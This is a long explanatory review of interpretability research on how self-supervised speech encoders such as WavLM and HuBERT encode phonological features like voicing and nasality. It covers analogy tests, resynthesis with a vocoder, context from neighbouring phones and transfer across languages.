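Before subtracting, Choi and colleagues split each of the 21 features into two numbers, so that + became (1, 0), − became (0, 1) and 0, which means "does not apply", became (0, 0). This distinguishes a change from 0 to + from a change from − to 0, which would both equal 1 if the features had the plain values 1, 0 and −1. They also excluded diphthongs, phones without a PanPhon entry and phones with fewer than 50 instances, which left 43 phones.

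The search produced 236 quadruplets. These probably come from 59 different sets of phones, because any of the four phones can be the one to predict and the paper's appendix counts each version separately. Many sets involve more than one feature. For example, going from [d] to [b] changes PanPhon's values for labial, coronal and "distributed", which describes how long the constriction is. The English sets cover 16 of the 21 features. The missing five include "spread glottis", which separates [pʰ] from [p].

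### A test that [p] alone could pass

Each instance of a phone gets one vector, the average of the frames it covers. For each quadruplet, Choi and colleagues drew random instances of the four phones 1,000 times and averaged the cosine between the real target and the predicted one. They compared this average, $\overline{\cos}$, with two others:

$$\overline{\cos}^{-} < \overline{\cos} < \overline{\cos}^{+}$$

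The average cosine between the target and instances of other phones is on the left, and the average between two instances of the target phone is on the right. An analogy succeeds if the prediction is closer to the target than a different phone is, but no closer than another instance of the target phone. The 99% confidence intervals must not overlap.

As an invented example, let [t] be (4, 0, 1), [d] be (4, 3, 1), [p] be (1, 0, 4) and [b] be (1, 2, 4). Subtracting [t] from [d] gives (0, 3, 0). Adding this difference to [p] gives a prediction of (1, 3, 4) for [b], which differs from the actual vector only in the second number.

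| Vector | Values | Cosine with the real [b] |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of [b] | (1, 2, 5) | 0.996 |
| Prediction, [p] + [d] − [t] | (1, 3, 4) | 0.984 |
| [p] | (1, 0, 4) | 0.900 |
| [d] | (4, 3, 1) | 0.599 |
| [t] | (4, 0, 1) | 0.423 |

The three other phones have an average cosine of 0.641. The prediction's 0.984 lies between that and 0.996, so the analogy succeeds.

But [p] would also pass with nothing added, because its cosine with [b] is 0.900, which lies in the same range. Even a step in the wrong direction can pass. If [d] were (4, 0, 4), the step would be (0, 0, 3) and the prediction would be (1, 0, 7), whose cosine with [b] is 0.895, slightly worse than for [p] alone. The average for the other phones would rise only to 0.698, so the analogy would still succeed. The paper's two baselines do not include the unmodified [p], so a high success rate is only moderate evidence that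 [b] and [d] share a voicing direction.

In a stricter test, Choi and colleagues grouped pairs of phones that differ in the same features and subtracted one phone's average vector from the other's in each pair. They then checked whether the differences within a group were more alike than those from shuffled pairs. The encoders again did better than plain acoustic measurements, which supports the idea of shared directions more directly. However, this test can use only 36 of the 236 quadruplets, too few to compare vowels with consonants.

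### Results on English

The encoders were the LARGE versions of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, each with 24 transformer blocks. The baselines were mel spectrograms and MFCCs, which summarise the spectrum compactly and were used in speech recognisers for decades.

| Representation | Analogies that succeed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | last |
| WavLM | 92% | last |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | middle |
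| MFCCs | 19% | |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | |

The gap between the encoders and the MFCCs is smaller than it looks. The 19% comes from computing MFCCs for the whole recording and then picking out the frames of each phone. When Choi and colleagues cut out the audio of each phone first, MFCCs reached 67%, more than wav2vec 2.0. They suspect that the score rose because this procedure adjusts the loudness of each phone separately. So some of the regularity is already in the sound. Voicing adds low-frequency energy to both [b] and [d], so even a simple description of the spectrum will show a similar step for both. Cutting the audio first made the encoders' results worse, which suggests that they use the surrounding speech to identify a phone.

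wav2vec 2.0's score may also understate how regular its vectors are. In its later layers, all cosines approach 1, whichever phones the team compared. The two baselines then lie so close together that a prediction can easily fall outside them.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test using only the middle frame of each phone instead of averaging all its frames, and the success rates were similar and often higher. A single 20-millisecond frame of [m] thus seems to contain voicing, nasality and labial place added together, along with some information about the neighbouring phones.

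Training on phone labels makes the analogies more regular. Choi and colleagues tested XLSR-53, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 53 languages, and two phone recognisers that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. Both recognisers had higher success rates on TIMIT than XLSR-53 in nearly every layer. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned MelHuBERT to recognise phones, the clusters in its neurons' activation patterns hardly changed. This may be because the models differ, but fine-tuning may also change the vectors that neurons add to the output more than it changes which neurons respond.

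### Why vowels peak earlier than consonants

In WavLM, the success rate peaks once in the first ten layers and again between layers 10 and 20, then reaches its highest value in the last layer. When Choi and colleagues separated the analogies into vowels and consonants, the vowel-only analogies accounted for the first peak. On TIMIT, consonants contributed to both of the earlier peaks. Both vowels and consonants did best in the last layer.

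The team's explanation is that a vowel can be identified from a short stretch of sound, while the evidence for a consonant extends into neighbouring sounds. In *apply*, a listener can recognise the [pʰ] from the changing resonances of the preceding vowel, the burst as the lips open, the noise that follows, and an [l] that begins without full voicing. An encoder has to combine several frames to use all of this, which may take more layers. This explanation is plausible but untested. The team found no clear sign that the layer depended on the particular feature or on the number of features in which the phones differed.

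Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Phone and Speaker Spatial Organization in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, found a similar order in models with 12 transformer layers. They compared how vowel vectors are arranged with how the same vowels are arranged by their first two formants, the resonances that mainly distinguish vowels. In HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, the two arrangements were most alike between layers 2 and 4. Instances of the same phone clustered best in the last layers of HuBERT and WavLM, but the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 did worse. Riera and colleagues attribute this to the training targets, since HuBERT and WavLM learn to predict clusters derived from acoustic measurements that separate phones well.

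It is less certain that articulatory features are most regular in the last layer. In Choi and colleagues' stricter test, which compares the steps directly, scores varied less with depth and were usually highest in the middle layers. They do not explain why the two tests give different results. The sudden rise at the end of HuBERT and WavLM may occur because phones move further apart there, which lowers the baseline for different phones and makes the main test easier to pass.

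### Turning the vectors back into sound

The second experiment asks whether more of a direction means more of the feature. Choi and colleagues computed a phonological vector for each of eight features, using vowels for four of them and consonants for the other four. The vector for feature $i$ is the difference between two averages:

$$v_i = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{phones with } +i\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{phones with } -i\,]$$

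They took WavLM's last-layer output for a recording, chose one phone at random, and added $\lambda v_i$ to each of that phone's frames. Adding the voicing vector with $\lambda = 1$ moves the frames by the average difference between voiced and voiceless consonants, and negative values of $\lambda$ move them the other way. They then produced the altered speech with a vocoder, a separate network they had trained on 585 hours of English to rebuild audio from WavLM's vectors.

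For each feature, the team modified 3,000 recordings, with $\lambda$ between −5 and 5, and measured how the sound of the phone changed. The results are rank correlations, which are 1 if the measurement always rises with $\lambda$, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it shows no consistent trend. A summary of *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]* on the website Paper Notes lists them as follows.

| Vector | Acoustic measurement | Correlation with $\lambda$ |
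|---|---|---|
| High | first formant | −0.80 |
| Low | first formant | +0.91 |
| Back | second formant | −0.76 |
| Round | second formant | −0.83 |
| Nasal | bandwidth of the first formant | −0.44 |
| Sonorant | ratio of regular vibration to noise | +0.65 |
| Strident | average frequency of the spectrum | +0.82 |
| Voice | average frequency of the spectrum | −0.72 |

Sonorants are sounds such as [m] and [l], in which air flows without building up pressure, and stridents are noisy sounds such as [s]. Seven of the eight results are what phoneticians would expect. For example, high vowels have a low first formant, and voicing adds energy at low frequencies.

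Nasality is the exception. Choi and colleagues list the expected correlation as negative, but they explain in their appendix that air in the nose damps and broadens the first formant, which would give a positive correlation. The measured correlation of −0.44 is also the weakest of the eight. The problem may be with the measurement rather than the vector. A [b] has hardly any first formant to measure during its closure, and turning the closure into an [m] could give it a clearer, narrower one. A spectrogram of a [b] with the nasal vector added does look more like [m], with a weaker burst and a low murmur.

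The clearest example of a gradual change is voicing in [b]. Phoneticians measure voice onset time, the delay between the release of a stop and the start of vocal fold vibration. It is short for the [b] of *bay* and long for the [pʰ] of *pay*. Choi and colleagues found that voicing began later as they subtracted more of the voicing vector from a [b], and earlier as they added more. When they added a large amount, voicing began before the lips opened, as it commonly does when French and Spanish speakers pronounce [b]. The same team's *Phonological Vector-based Speech Editing Demo* lets visitors try this on their own recordings.

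Some changes level off because a sound that is already sonorant, or a consonant that is already voiced, can't become much more so.

### How much of the effect comes from the vocoder

The voicing example is surprising because the team added the same vector to every frame of the [b], yet the timing of events within it changed. The team concludes that WavLM's vectors describe how a sound develops over time. But the vocoder could also be responsible. It was trained only on real speech, in which a strongly voiced stop tends to have early voicing, so it may turn an unusual input into the nearest sound from its training. It may also smooth a sudden change into a gradual one.

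Two checks reduce this worry. With $\lambda = 0$, the rebuilt speech had nearly the same acoustic measurements as the original, so the vocoder doesn't distort them by itself. When Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with MFCCs and a vocoder trained on them, changing $\lambda$ had little or no consistent effect, even though MFCCs had passed many of the analogy tests, so a vocoder and a difference of averages are not enough to produce the result. Neither check covers large values of $\lambda$, where WavLM's vectors are unlike anything in the vocoder's training data, and they acknowledge that some of the behaviour may be specific to the one vocoder they used.

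The experiment shows that another network can read degrees of voicing from the altered vectors. It doesn't show that WavLM itself uses the voicing direction, because the team changed the vectors after the last block, where no later part of WavLM could process them. To test whether it does, one would have to change the vectors along that direction in an earlier layer and measure the effect on the model's own predictions.

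A different readout, which has no vocoder, confirms that the directions carry much of the information about phones. The recogniser in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* measures how far the middle frame of a sound extends along each phonological vector, and picks the phone whose PanPhon values match best. Its error rate counts a wrong phone less if it shares features with the right one. On TIMIT, this rate was 22.9, compared with 7.2 for a WavLM fully fine-tuned on the same recordings. With hand-marked phone boundaries, it fell to 11.1, so more than half of the errors came from finding the boundaries. Vectors computed from 18 recordings worked about as well as those computed from all 4,620.

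### What an average voicing vector contains

The two experiments use different voicing vectors. In the analogies, the vector comes from one pair, such as [d] and [t]. In the resynthesis, it comes from all voiced and all voiceless consonants, and these groups differ in more than voicing.

The imaginary encoder that builds [p], [b], [t], [d], [m] and [n] from the perpendicular directions $d_V$, $d_N$ and $d_L$ makes this easy to calculate. Half of the voiced sounds are nasal and none of the voiceless ones are, while half of each group is labial. Subtracting the averages gives

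$$v_{\text{voice}} = d_V + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_N$$

Adding the voicing vector to [p] produces a vector halfway between [b] and [m], whereas adding [d] − [t] would produce exactly [b]. The nasal vector is $d_N + \tfrac{1}{2} d_V$, and its cosine with the voicing vector is 0.8, although the encoder's own directions for the two features, $d_N$ and $d_V$, are orthogonal.

WavLM's vectors overlap in the same way. Choi and colleagues found positive cosines between the nasal, sonorant and voicing vectors, and point out that nasals are always sonorant and sonorants are almost always voiced. Adding the voicing vector may therefore also make the sound more like a nasal or an [l], which would explain part of the fall in average frequency. The shared measurements can't rule this out, nor can they separate rounding from backness, since both lower the second formant.

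Averages can also hide differences between phones. English [b] and [p] differ mainly in the timing of voicing, while [z] and [s] differ in whether the vocal folds vibrate during the hiss. An encoder could have a separate direction for each contrast, and the average would lie between them. When the team computed vectors from a single pair of phones, their cosine with the average vector was only about 0.5, even with hundreds of instances of each phone. The low cosine is consistent with the encoder treating pairs differently, but it isn't clear evidence of that, because some pairs, such as [b] and [s], differ in several features, which would also lower the cosine. Repeating the comparison with pairs that differ only in voicing would show whether it does.

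One can compute a difference of averages for any division of the phones, even [p] and [n] against everything else, and use it to push sounds towards the average of [p] and [n]. The analogies are better evidence because the step comes from one pair of phones and has to work on another. But a regular step may reflect a consistent difference in sound rather than the articulatory feature it is named after. Choi and colleagues tested only PanPhon's features, and say that this makes it hard to tell which.

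Consistent directions can also correspond to something other than speech sounds. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) studied encoders optimised to recognise words. They found a linear structure that links English nouns and verbs to their regular inflected forms, such as *dog* to *dogs*. This structure did not directly follow phonological or morphological units.

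### Directions without matching neurons

A network can represent voicing as a direction without having a neuron for it. The two hypothetical feedforward networks below have different neurons but produce the same output for every phone.

| Network | Neuron responds to | Vector it adds |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per phone | [t] | (1, 0, 0) |
| | [d] | (1, 1, 0) |
| | [p] | (1, 0, 1) |
| | [b] | (1, 1, 1) |
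| One neuron per feature | all four stops | (1, 0, 0) |
| | voiced stops | (0, 1, 0) |
| | labial stops | (0, 0, 1) |

In both networks, [d] − [t] + [p] equals [b] exactly, and the voicing direction is (0, 1, 0). In the first network, however, no neuron responds to voiced stops as a class or adds a vector along that direction. The analogy test depends only on the sum of what the neurons add, so its result is the same for both networks. Deleting neurons could distinguish them, because the first network would lose only [b] without its [b] neuron, while the second would confuse [b] with [p] and [d] with [t] without its voicing neuron.

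The results of Choi and colleagues therefore don't conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding of neurons for vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants. Those neurons make MelHuBERT look somewhat like the second network, at least for broad classes, but they don't show that it has neurons for nasality or place. The analogies don't show that HuBERT or WavLM has such neurons either. An encoder could have a few neurons for broad classes, many for single phones, and regular directions for all the features in its output.

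Subtraction also removes the contributions of some neurons that a search for neurons would find. In their follow-up study, Lin and colleagues noticed neurons that respond to every cluster of speech sounds. If such a neuron is equally active on [d] and [t], its contribution cancels in [d] − [t]. The contribution of the neuron for all four stops in the second network cancels in the same way.

A researcher could compare the two kinds of evidence directly by calculating the cosine between each neuron's output vector and the encoder's voicing vector at the same block. High cosines for the voiced-consonant neurons would mean these neurons help build the voicing vector. Low cosines would suggest that it comes from many less selective neurons, from attention or from earlier blocks. Neither team reports this comparison, and they worked mainly with different models.

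The evidence on directions does not cover Whisper, because Choi and colleagues tested only self-supervised encoders and phone recognisers built on one of them. But the neurons that Reid labelled by ear all come from Whisper. Whisper is trained to produce correct spelling rather than to predict masked sounds, so its encoder may separate [b] from [p] without the difference between them matching the difference between [d] and [t].

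## How one frame represents neighbouring sounds

The frames of a phone contain information about the sounds on either side as well as the phone itself, although the voicing analogies treat them as describing only that phone. An encoder needs the information about neighbouring sounds for masked prediction, but it also has to represent which sound each piece of information belongs to. For example, a frame from the [s] of *snap* may encode that the next sound is voiced. If the encoder represented this in the same way as voicing in the current sound, the [s] would resemble a [z].

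### How far the context reaches

In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) calculated how much a frame's vector changes when the input at another moment changes slightly. In HuBERT BASE, the influence of other moments falls steeply with distance, about equally before and after the frame. The share of influence from outside the frame grows until about the seventh block and then levels off, and wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM behave similarly.

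Meng and Tang's team also tested whether a linear probe could still recognise phones after they removed distant speech. When they kept all the earlier speech but only 400 milliseconds of later speech, the phone error rate rose from 11.9% to 12.5%. Phones in TIMIT last 83 milliseconds on average, so 400 milliseconds is about five phones. These measurements show how much of the surrounding audio affects a frame, but not what the frame represents about that audio.

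### Analogies for the previous and next phone

To find out, Choi and colleagues extended their single-frame analogies to neighbouring phones, again with wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They call the phone that a frame belongs to $p^0$, the one before it $p^{-1}$ and the one after it $p^{+1}$. For the previous phone, the prediction becomes

$$r_{\text{after }[b]} \approx r_{\text{after }[p]} + (r_{\text{after }[d]} - r_{\text{after }[t]})$$

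where $r_{\text{after }[b]}$ is the middle frame of a phone that follows a [b]. The analogies succeeded for the current phone and, less often, for its immediate neighbours, mainly in the later layers. Two phones away, the success rate was close to zero.

The team then kept the target phone fixed and took frames from different points in and around it. In WavLM's last layer, the success rate was high throughout the phone, fell across the phones next to it and approached zero two phones away. HuBERT showed a similar pattern on TIMIT, while wav2vec 2.0 did poorly. Mel spectrograms and MFCCs worked only near the centre of the phone.

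The low success rates for neighbours probably understate what a frame contains. The frame after a [b] might belong to a vowel in one recording and to an [l] in the next, and this difference affects the cosine more than the voicing of the [b] does. Averaging over many frames removes most of this variation, so the team used averages to look for the directions themselves.

### A separate voicing direction for each position

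Choi and colleagues computed a phonological vector for each position by grouping frames according to a neighbour's features. For voicing in the previous phone, it is

$$v_{\text{voice}}^{-1} = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid p^{-1}\text{ voiced}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid p^{-1}\text{ voiceless}\,]$$

On their account, a frame is roughly a sum over positions and features:

$$r \approx c + \sum_{k=-2}^{2} \sum_i s_i(p^k)\, v_i^{k}$$

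Here $c$ is a constant and $s_i(p^k)$ is 1 if the phone at position $k$ has feature $i$, and 0 otherwise. In *snap*, the [s] is voiceless and comes before voiced [n], while the vowel is voiced and comes before voiceless [p]. If all positions shared one voicing vector, and we counted only the current and next phones, both frames would contain that vector once, and we couldn't tell which phone was voiced. With perpendicular vectors for the two positions, the voicing coordinates (current, next) would be (0, 1) for the [s] frame and (1, 0) for the vowel frame.

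The measurements are consistent with separate directions for each position. Vectors for different positions have cosines close to zero, even when they represent the same feature. Within a position, the nasal, sonorant and voicing vectors overlap as before, and the vectors for high and low vowels have strongly negative cosines. In every layer of all three encoders, vectors for the same position and the same class of sounds (vowels or consonants) were more alike on average than other pairs. The vectors also get shorter with distance from the current phone, so the current phone affects a frame most and phones two places away affect it least.

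The near-zero cosine shows that the encoder doesn't reuse one voicing direction for every position. Training need not have pushed the directions apart, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a cosine within 0.06 of zero about 95% of the time.

The team also found a similar pattern of cosines between features at each position, even two phones away, where the analogies fail. Sampling noise could produce some of this pattern. If the phone two places back had no effect on a frame, the vectors for "high" and "low" at that position would be pure noise, but they would still have a negative cosine, because every frame in the high group is also in the non-low group. Noise should average out over TIMIT's 4,620 training recordings, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how long a noise vector is.

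Other networks represent order differently. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studies a small recurrent network that reads a word as phoneme symbols, stores it in a single vector and then repeats it. The team edited this vector to replace one phoneme and checked whether the network produced the intended word. Edits worked best when the team modelled a phoneme's direction as shrinking and rotating with its place in the word. These edits worked 93% of the time when the result was a real word and 72% when it was an invented one. Edits based on a separate subspace (set of directions) for each place or pair of places worked at most 23% of the time.

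The recurrent network must fit a whole word into one vector, whereas WavLM produces a new vector every 20 milliseconds and needs to represent only a few neighbouring sounds in each. This may be why their solutions differ. Momeni and colleagues also showed that the recurrent network uses its code by changing the code and observing the output. Choi and colleagues only measured WavLM's directions, so we don't yet know whether its later layers use them to tell the positions apart.

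### What happens at a boundary

A frame could represent its context by time, such as "voiced 80 milliseconds ago", or by phone, such as "the previous phone was voiced". To find out which, Choi and colleagues tracked the cosines from five frames before TIMIT's hand-marked phone boundaries to five frames after. If frames represent context by phone, then when a voiceless phone is followed by a voiced one, the vector for "next phone is voiced" should match the frames before the boundary, and the vector for "this phone is voiced" should match the frames after it. On average, the two cosine curves crossed at the marked boundary, for both vowel and consonant features.

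The crossing point alone is weak evidence, because curves that fall and rise gradually also cross at the boundary if they are symmetrical around it. Plots of single recordings are more convincing. In the word *catch*, frames match the vectors for a low vowel and a strident consonant at the next, current or previous position, depending on which phone the frame belongs to. Over a whole sentence, the cosines often move in steps that line up with the phones, though some steps are weak or irregular. Readers can plot their own recordings with the team's *Orthogonal Subspace Demo*. Its default scale runs from −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests that most of the cosines are modest.

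### A perfect detector with a score of zero

The results for neighbouring phones are about directions. The team did not look for single neurons or dictionary units that track neighbouring phones. If such units exist, the usual labels would misdescribe them. The table shows how three hypothetical units would respond to the 18 frames of *snap*.

| Frames | Phone | "This phone is nasal" | "Next phone is nasal" | "Previous phone is nasal" |
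|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | [s] | | active | |
| 6–8 | [n] | active | | |
| 9–14 | [ae] | | | active |
| 15–18 | [p] | | | |

All three units detect their properties perfectly, but if a researcher scores them against the label of each frame, only the first is ever active on a nasal. The "next phone is nasal" unit is active on five frames of [s], so it would seem to detect [s]. In *pan* it would be active on the vowel, and in *elm* on the [l]. Since [s], [ae] and [l] are not a natural class, the unit would look polysemantic, although it responds to only one property.

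How such a unit fares depends on the labelling rule:

- Under the majority rule of Aparin and colleagues, the unit would probably get no label, because its active frames would be spread over many different vowels. A narrower unit for "next phone is [ng]" could get a wrong one. In English, [ng] often follows the vowel of *sing*, so the rule might call it a unit for that vowel.
- The thresholds of Lin and colleagues, 1% of a phone's frames and 80% of the phones in a class, would probably make it a vowel neuron. Nearly all English vowels come before nasals more than 1% of the time, while [w], [y] and several other consonants hardly ever do. If each phone were its own class, it would belong to too many sets to count at all.
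- Class averages like Parra's would also be higher for vowels than for most consonants.

Krug and Stober's activation profiles would do better than labels for single frames, because they include time. A neuron that responds when the next phone is nasal would peak just before each [n]. Someone who listens to the audio around a neuron's peaks, as Reid did, would also hear the nasal. Reid's "an/in/on" unit may be such a neuron. Aparin and colleagues found two units in HuBERT's eleventh layer that clearly depend on context, one for the beginning of speech and one for its end. Labels for single frames would associate these units with whichever phones begin or end a recording.

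An obvious remedy is to score each unit against the previous, current and next phones. For nasality, the score at position $k$ would be

$$\frac{\#\{t : z_j(t) > \theta,\; p^k_t \text{ is nasal}\}}{\#\{t : z_j(t) > \theta\}}$$

where $p^k_t$ is the phone $k$ places from the one that contains frame $t$. In *snap*, the "next phone is nasal" unit scores 0 out of 5 at $k = 0$ and 5 out of 5 at $k = 1$. However, neighbouring phones are not independent. A unit for the vowel of *sing* would also score fairly well for "next phone is [ng]". To separate the two, a researcher would have to hold the current phone constant and compare, for example, the vowels of *king* and *kick*.

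Even then, the unit might be responding to the current frame, since the vowel of *pan* already sounds partly nasal, although its phone label doesn't show this. The [s] of *snap* is a better test, because speakers must keep the velum raised to build up the pressure for the hiss. If a unit were active on [s] before [n] but not before [t], the difference would be hard to explain by the sound of the [s] alone.

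Context also affects how many units a phone seems to have. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) examines clusters of frames from HuBERT and another self-supervised encoder. The same phoneme fell into different clusters in different contexts. As the number of clusters increased, they matched speakers more closely, but their match with phonemes peaked and then declined. A dictionary might likewise have several units for [ae], one for each kind of neighbour. Counting these as separate [ae] detectors would make the phone's representation look more redundant than it is.

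A frame can also carry information about the word it belongs to, beyond its neighbouring phones. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar subtracted from each frame the part of its vector that they could predict from its phoneme and the phonemes on either side. They then trained a linear probe to identify the word from what was left of a single frame. Guessing the most common word for each sequence of three phonemes would be right 50% of the time. In the ninth and tenth blocks of HuBERT BASE, and the seventh and eighth of wav2vec 2.0, the probe scored well above that for words of three to six phonemes. A unit that is active on only some instances of [eh] may therefore depend on the word, as Reid's neuron for "said" appears to, and labels for adjacent phones would not capture that dependence.

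### Finding boundaries and phones with the same directions

The recogniser in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, from July 2026, also finds the boundaries between phones. It projects each frame of WavLM's last layer onto the vector for each feature and rescales the result:

$$m_{t,i} = \frac{4}{\lambda_i}\,(r_t \cdot v_i - \alpha_i)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the midpoint between the average projections of phones with and without the feature, and $\lambda_i$ is the difference between those two averages. An average phone with the feature gets a value of 2, and an average phone without it gets −2. The values for all features over time form the activation map. Because the program matches these values to PanPhon's feature values, it can name phones that never occurred in the training data.

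Frame values change quickly at phone boundaries, so the simplest boundary signal is 1 minus the cosine between the values of adjacent frames. The team combined this signal with differences over wider gaps, changes in the mel spectrogram, and a "backward contrast". For the backward contrast, a linear map predicts the previous phone's feature values from the current frame. Just after a boundary, this prediction should resemble an earlier frame more than the current one.

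The table compares the method with three versions of WavLM that the team fully fine-tuned on the same TIMIT recordings. The boundary score is the R-value, which is 100 when a program finds every boundary to within 20 milliseconds and adds no extra ones. The seven other collections include conversation, foreign accents, speech disorders and other languages. The phone error rate again gives less weight to near misses.

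| Method | Boundaries, TIMIT | Boundaries, seven other collections | Phone errors, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on phone sequences | 70.6 | 61.9 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuned on a phone label for each frame | 89.6 | 69.2 | 34.2 |
| Fine-tuned on boundaries only | 85.8 | 68.5 | |
| Activation mapping | 80.0 | 72.0 | 28.9 |

Activation mapping is less accurate than two of the fine-tuned models at finding boundaries on TIMIT, but it is the most accurate on unfamiliar recordings. It estimates about 47,000 numbers from the training data, whereas fine-tuning adjusts some 316 million. The Montreal Forced Aligner scored 82.4 on TIMIT when given the correct transcript. The results on unfamiliar recordings strengthen the case that the directions for the current phone are a general property of WavLM's vectors, because directions fitted only to the details of TIMIT would be of little use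 elsewhere.

They add less to the evidence about neighbouring phones. Only the backward contrast uses information about those phones, and adding this contrast raised the boundary score on TIMIT from 77.6 to 78.7. The linear map can also exploit regularities of English. For example, vowels mostly follow consonants, so a vowel frame with no trace of the previous phone would still allow a fair guess about it.

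Most of the method's errors on TIMIT were missed boundaries. It missed 57% of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and an approximant (a consonant such as [w] or [l] that hardly obstructs the air). The team suspects that the feature values change more gradually there. If so, the frames around such a boundary don't clearly belong to either phone, and a unit's score will depend on where the annotator or the aligner placed the boundary.

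## Whether languages share the same units

Activation mapping uses directions computed from English recordings, but it also identified phones in other languages. An encoder could make this possible in several ways, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An encoder can represent phones that it never heard in training | A test on phones that the training language lacks |
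| One direction serves several languages | A direction computed in one language and tested in another |
| One unit serves several languages | The same neuron or dictionary unit, tracked in two languages and then removed |

The last claim does not follow from the others. Suppose an encoder has one neuron for English [b] and another for French [b], and both add the same vector to the output. A direction computed from English would work perfectly on French, but removing the English neuron would not harm recognition of French.

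### Phones that English lacks

Choi and colleagues repeated their analogy test on VoxAngeles, a set of recordings from the UCLA Phonetics Archive with marked phone boundaries. It covers 95 languages from 21 families and leaves out English, the only language on which wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM were trained. The search for analogies produced 468 sets of four phones, and 316 (68%) contain at least one phone absent from TIMIT's English.

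| Representation | Success on English | Success on the 95 languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| MFCCs, with each phone cut out first | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

These rates include the 152 sets whose phones all occur in English. Even if WavLM passed all 152, it must also have passed about 90% of the sets with an unfamiliar phone. By the same calculation, the minimum is only about 19% for HuBERT and 10% for wav2vec 2.0. Both also did worse than MFCCs computed from the isolated phones, so their results are weak evidence that they represent unfamiliar phones in a regular way. In the stricter test, which compares the steps between phones directly, all three encoders did better than the acoustic measurements, though less well than on English.

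The gap between HuBERT and WavLM is surprising, because they have similar training objectives and did about equally well on English. The training recordings may be one reason. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 were trained on audiobooks, while much of the UCLA archive consists of word lists recorded in the field, often with background noise. WavLM was trained to ignore added noise, and its training data included spontaneous speech and recordings from the European Parliament. People there speak English with many accents, so the data may have included some of the "unfamiliar" phones. wav2vec 2.0 has the further problem that all cosines in its later layers approach 1. Choi and colleagues say their results cannot isolate the causes.

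Scoring the 152 English-only sets separately would help identify why HuBERT fails. If it fails on those sets as often as on the other 316, the cause is probably the recordings rather than the phones.

The experiment is also weak evidence about any single language, because the team pooled all the recordings. In one draw, the [b] might come from one language, the [p] from another, and the [d] and [t] from two more. Pooling can even create a shared direction where none exists. In this invented example, two languages contribute the same number of recordings, and each cell shows what voicing adds to the vector.

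| | From [t] to [d] | From [p] to [b] |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Language B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pooled average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The pooled steps agree exactly, even though the two languages' voicing directions are perpendicular. Testing each language separately would require enough instances of all four phones in that language. Even after pooling, only 57 of the 567 phones in VoxAngeles occurred at least 50 times, the minimum for the test. These 57 are presumably sounds that many languages use. No set tests "constricted glottis", the feature that distinguishes ejectives (stops made with a closed glottis).

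Choi and colleagues also tried to produce a vowel that English lacks. They added the English rounding vector to [i], the vowel of *see*, and rebuilt the sound with a vocoder trained on English. The formants fell, as they do when a speaker rounds the lips to say the vowel of French *tu*. But the rounded vowels of English are mostly back vowels, so backness may account for some of the fall.

Even if an encoder represents an unfamiliar phone well, a recogniser built on it may not report that phone. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) tested two multilingual phone recognisers, POWSM and PhoneticXeus, on 43 languages absent from their training. A classifier showed which training language each recogniser treated the speech as. Recall of phonemes missing from that training language was 5 to 6 percentage points lower in the third of recordings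 where the recogniser was most confident of the language than in the third where it was least confident. Recall of phonemes shared by the training language and the spoken language was slightly higher in the most confident third.

### Moving a direction to another language

In an early comparison across languages, *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019) trained classifiers on each layer of two separate recognisers, one English and one Arabic, and compared how accuracy changed from layer to layer. The correlation between the languages was 0.87 for place of articulation and 0.82 for manner. It reached 0.98 for sounds made with the lips, even though only the English group included [p], [f] and [v]. But the two models share no neurons or directions, so the result shows only that similar information becomes available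 at similar depths.

A multilingual model allows a more direct test, because a classifier trained on one language can run unchanged on another. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, did this with Whisper large-v3 and audiobooks of *The Little Prince* in English, French and Mandarin Chinese. Pronunciation dictionaries gave 63 phonemes, of which all three languages share 19. For each shared phoneme, the team trained a linear classifier on about half of the book in one language and tested it on the other half in the other two. The score is

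$$A = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{phoneme present}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{phoneme absent}) - 1$$

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that detects 70% of the words with /m/ and correctly rejects 80% of the others scores 0.5.

Classifiers on the encoder's last layer transferred better than those on the first. English classifiers worked better on French than on Chinese, and French ones worked better on English than on Chinese. Zada and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart but don't give the numbers in the text.

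A linear classifier uses one direction, so successful transfer means that the same direction helps to detect a phoneme in both languages. But these classifiers averaged all the frames in a word and predicted whether the phoneme occurred anywhere in it, so related words could explain some of the transfer between English and French. A classifier that partly recognised *planet* would also do well on *planète*, but would have no such advantage in Chinese. Classifiers trained on single frames would largely avoid this problem.

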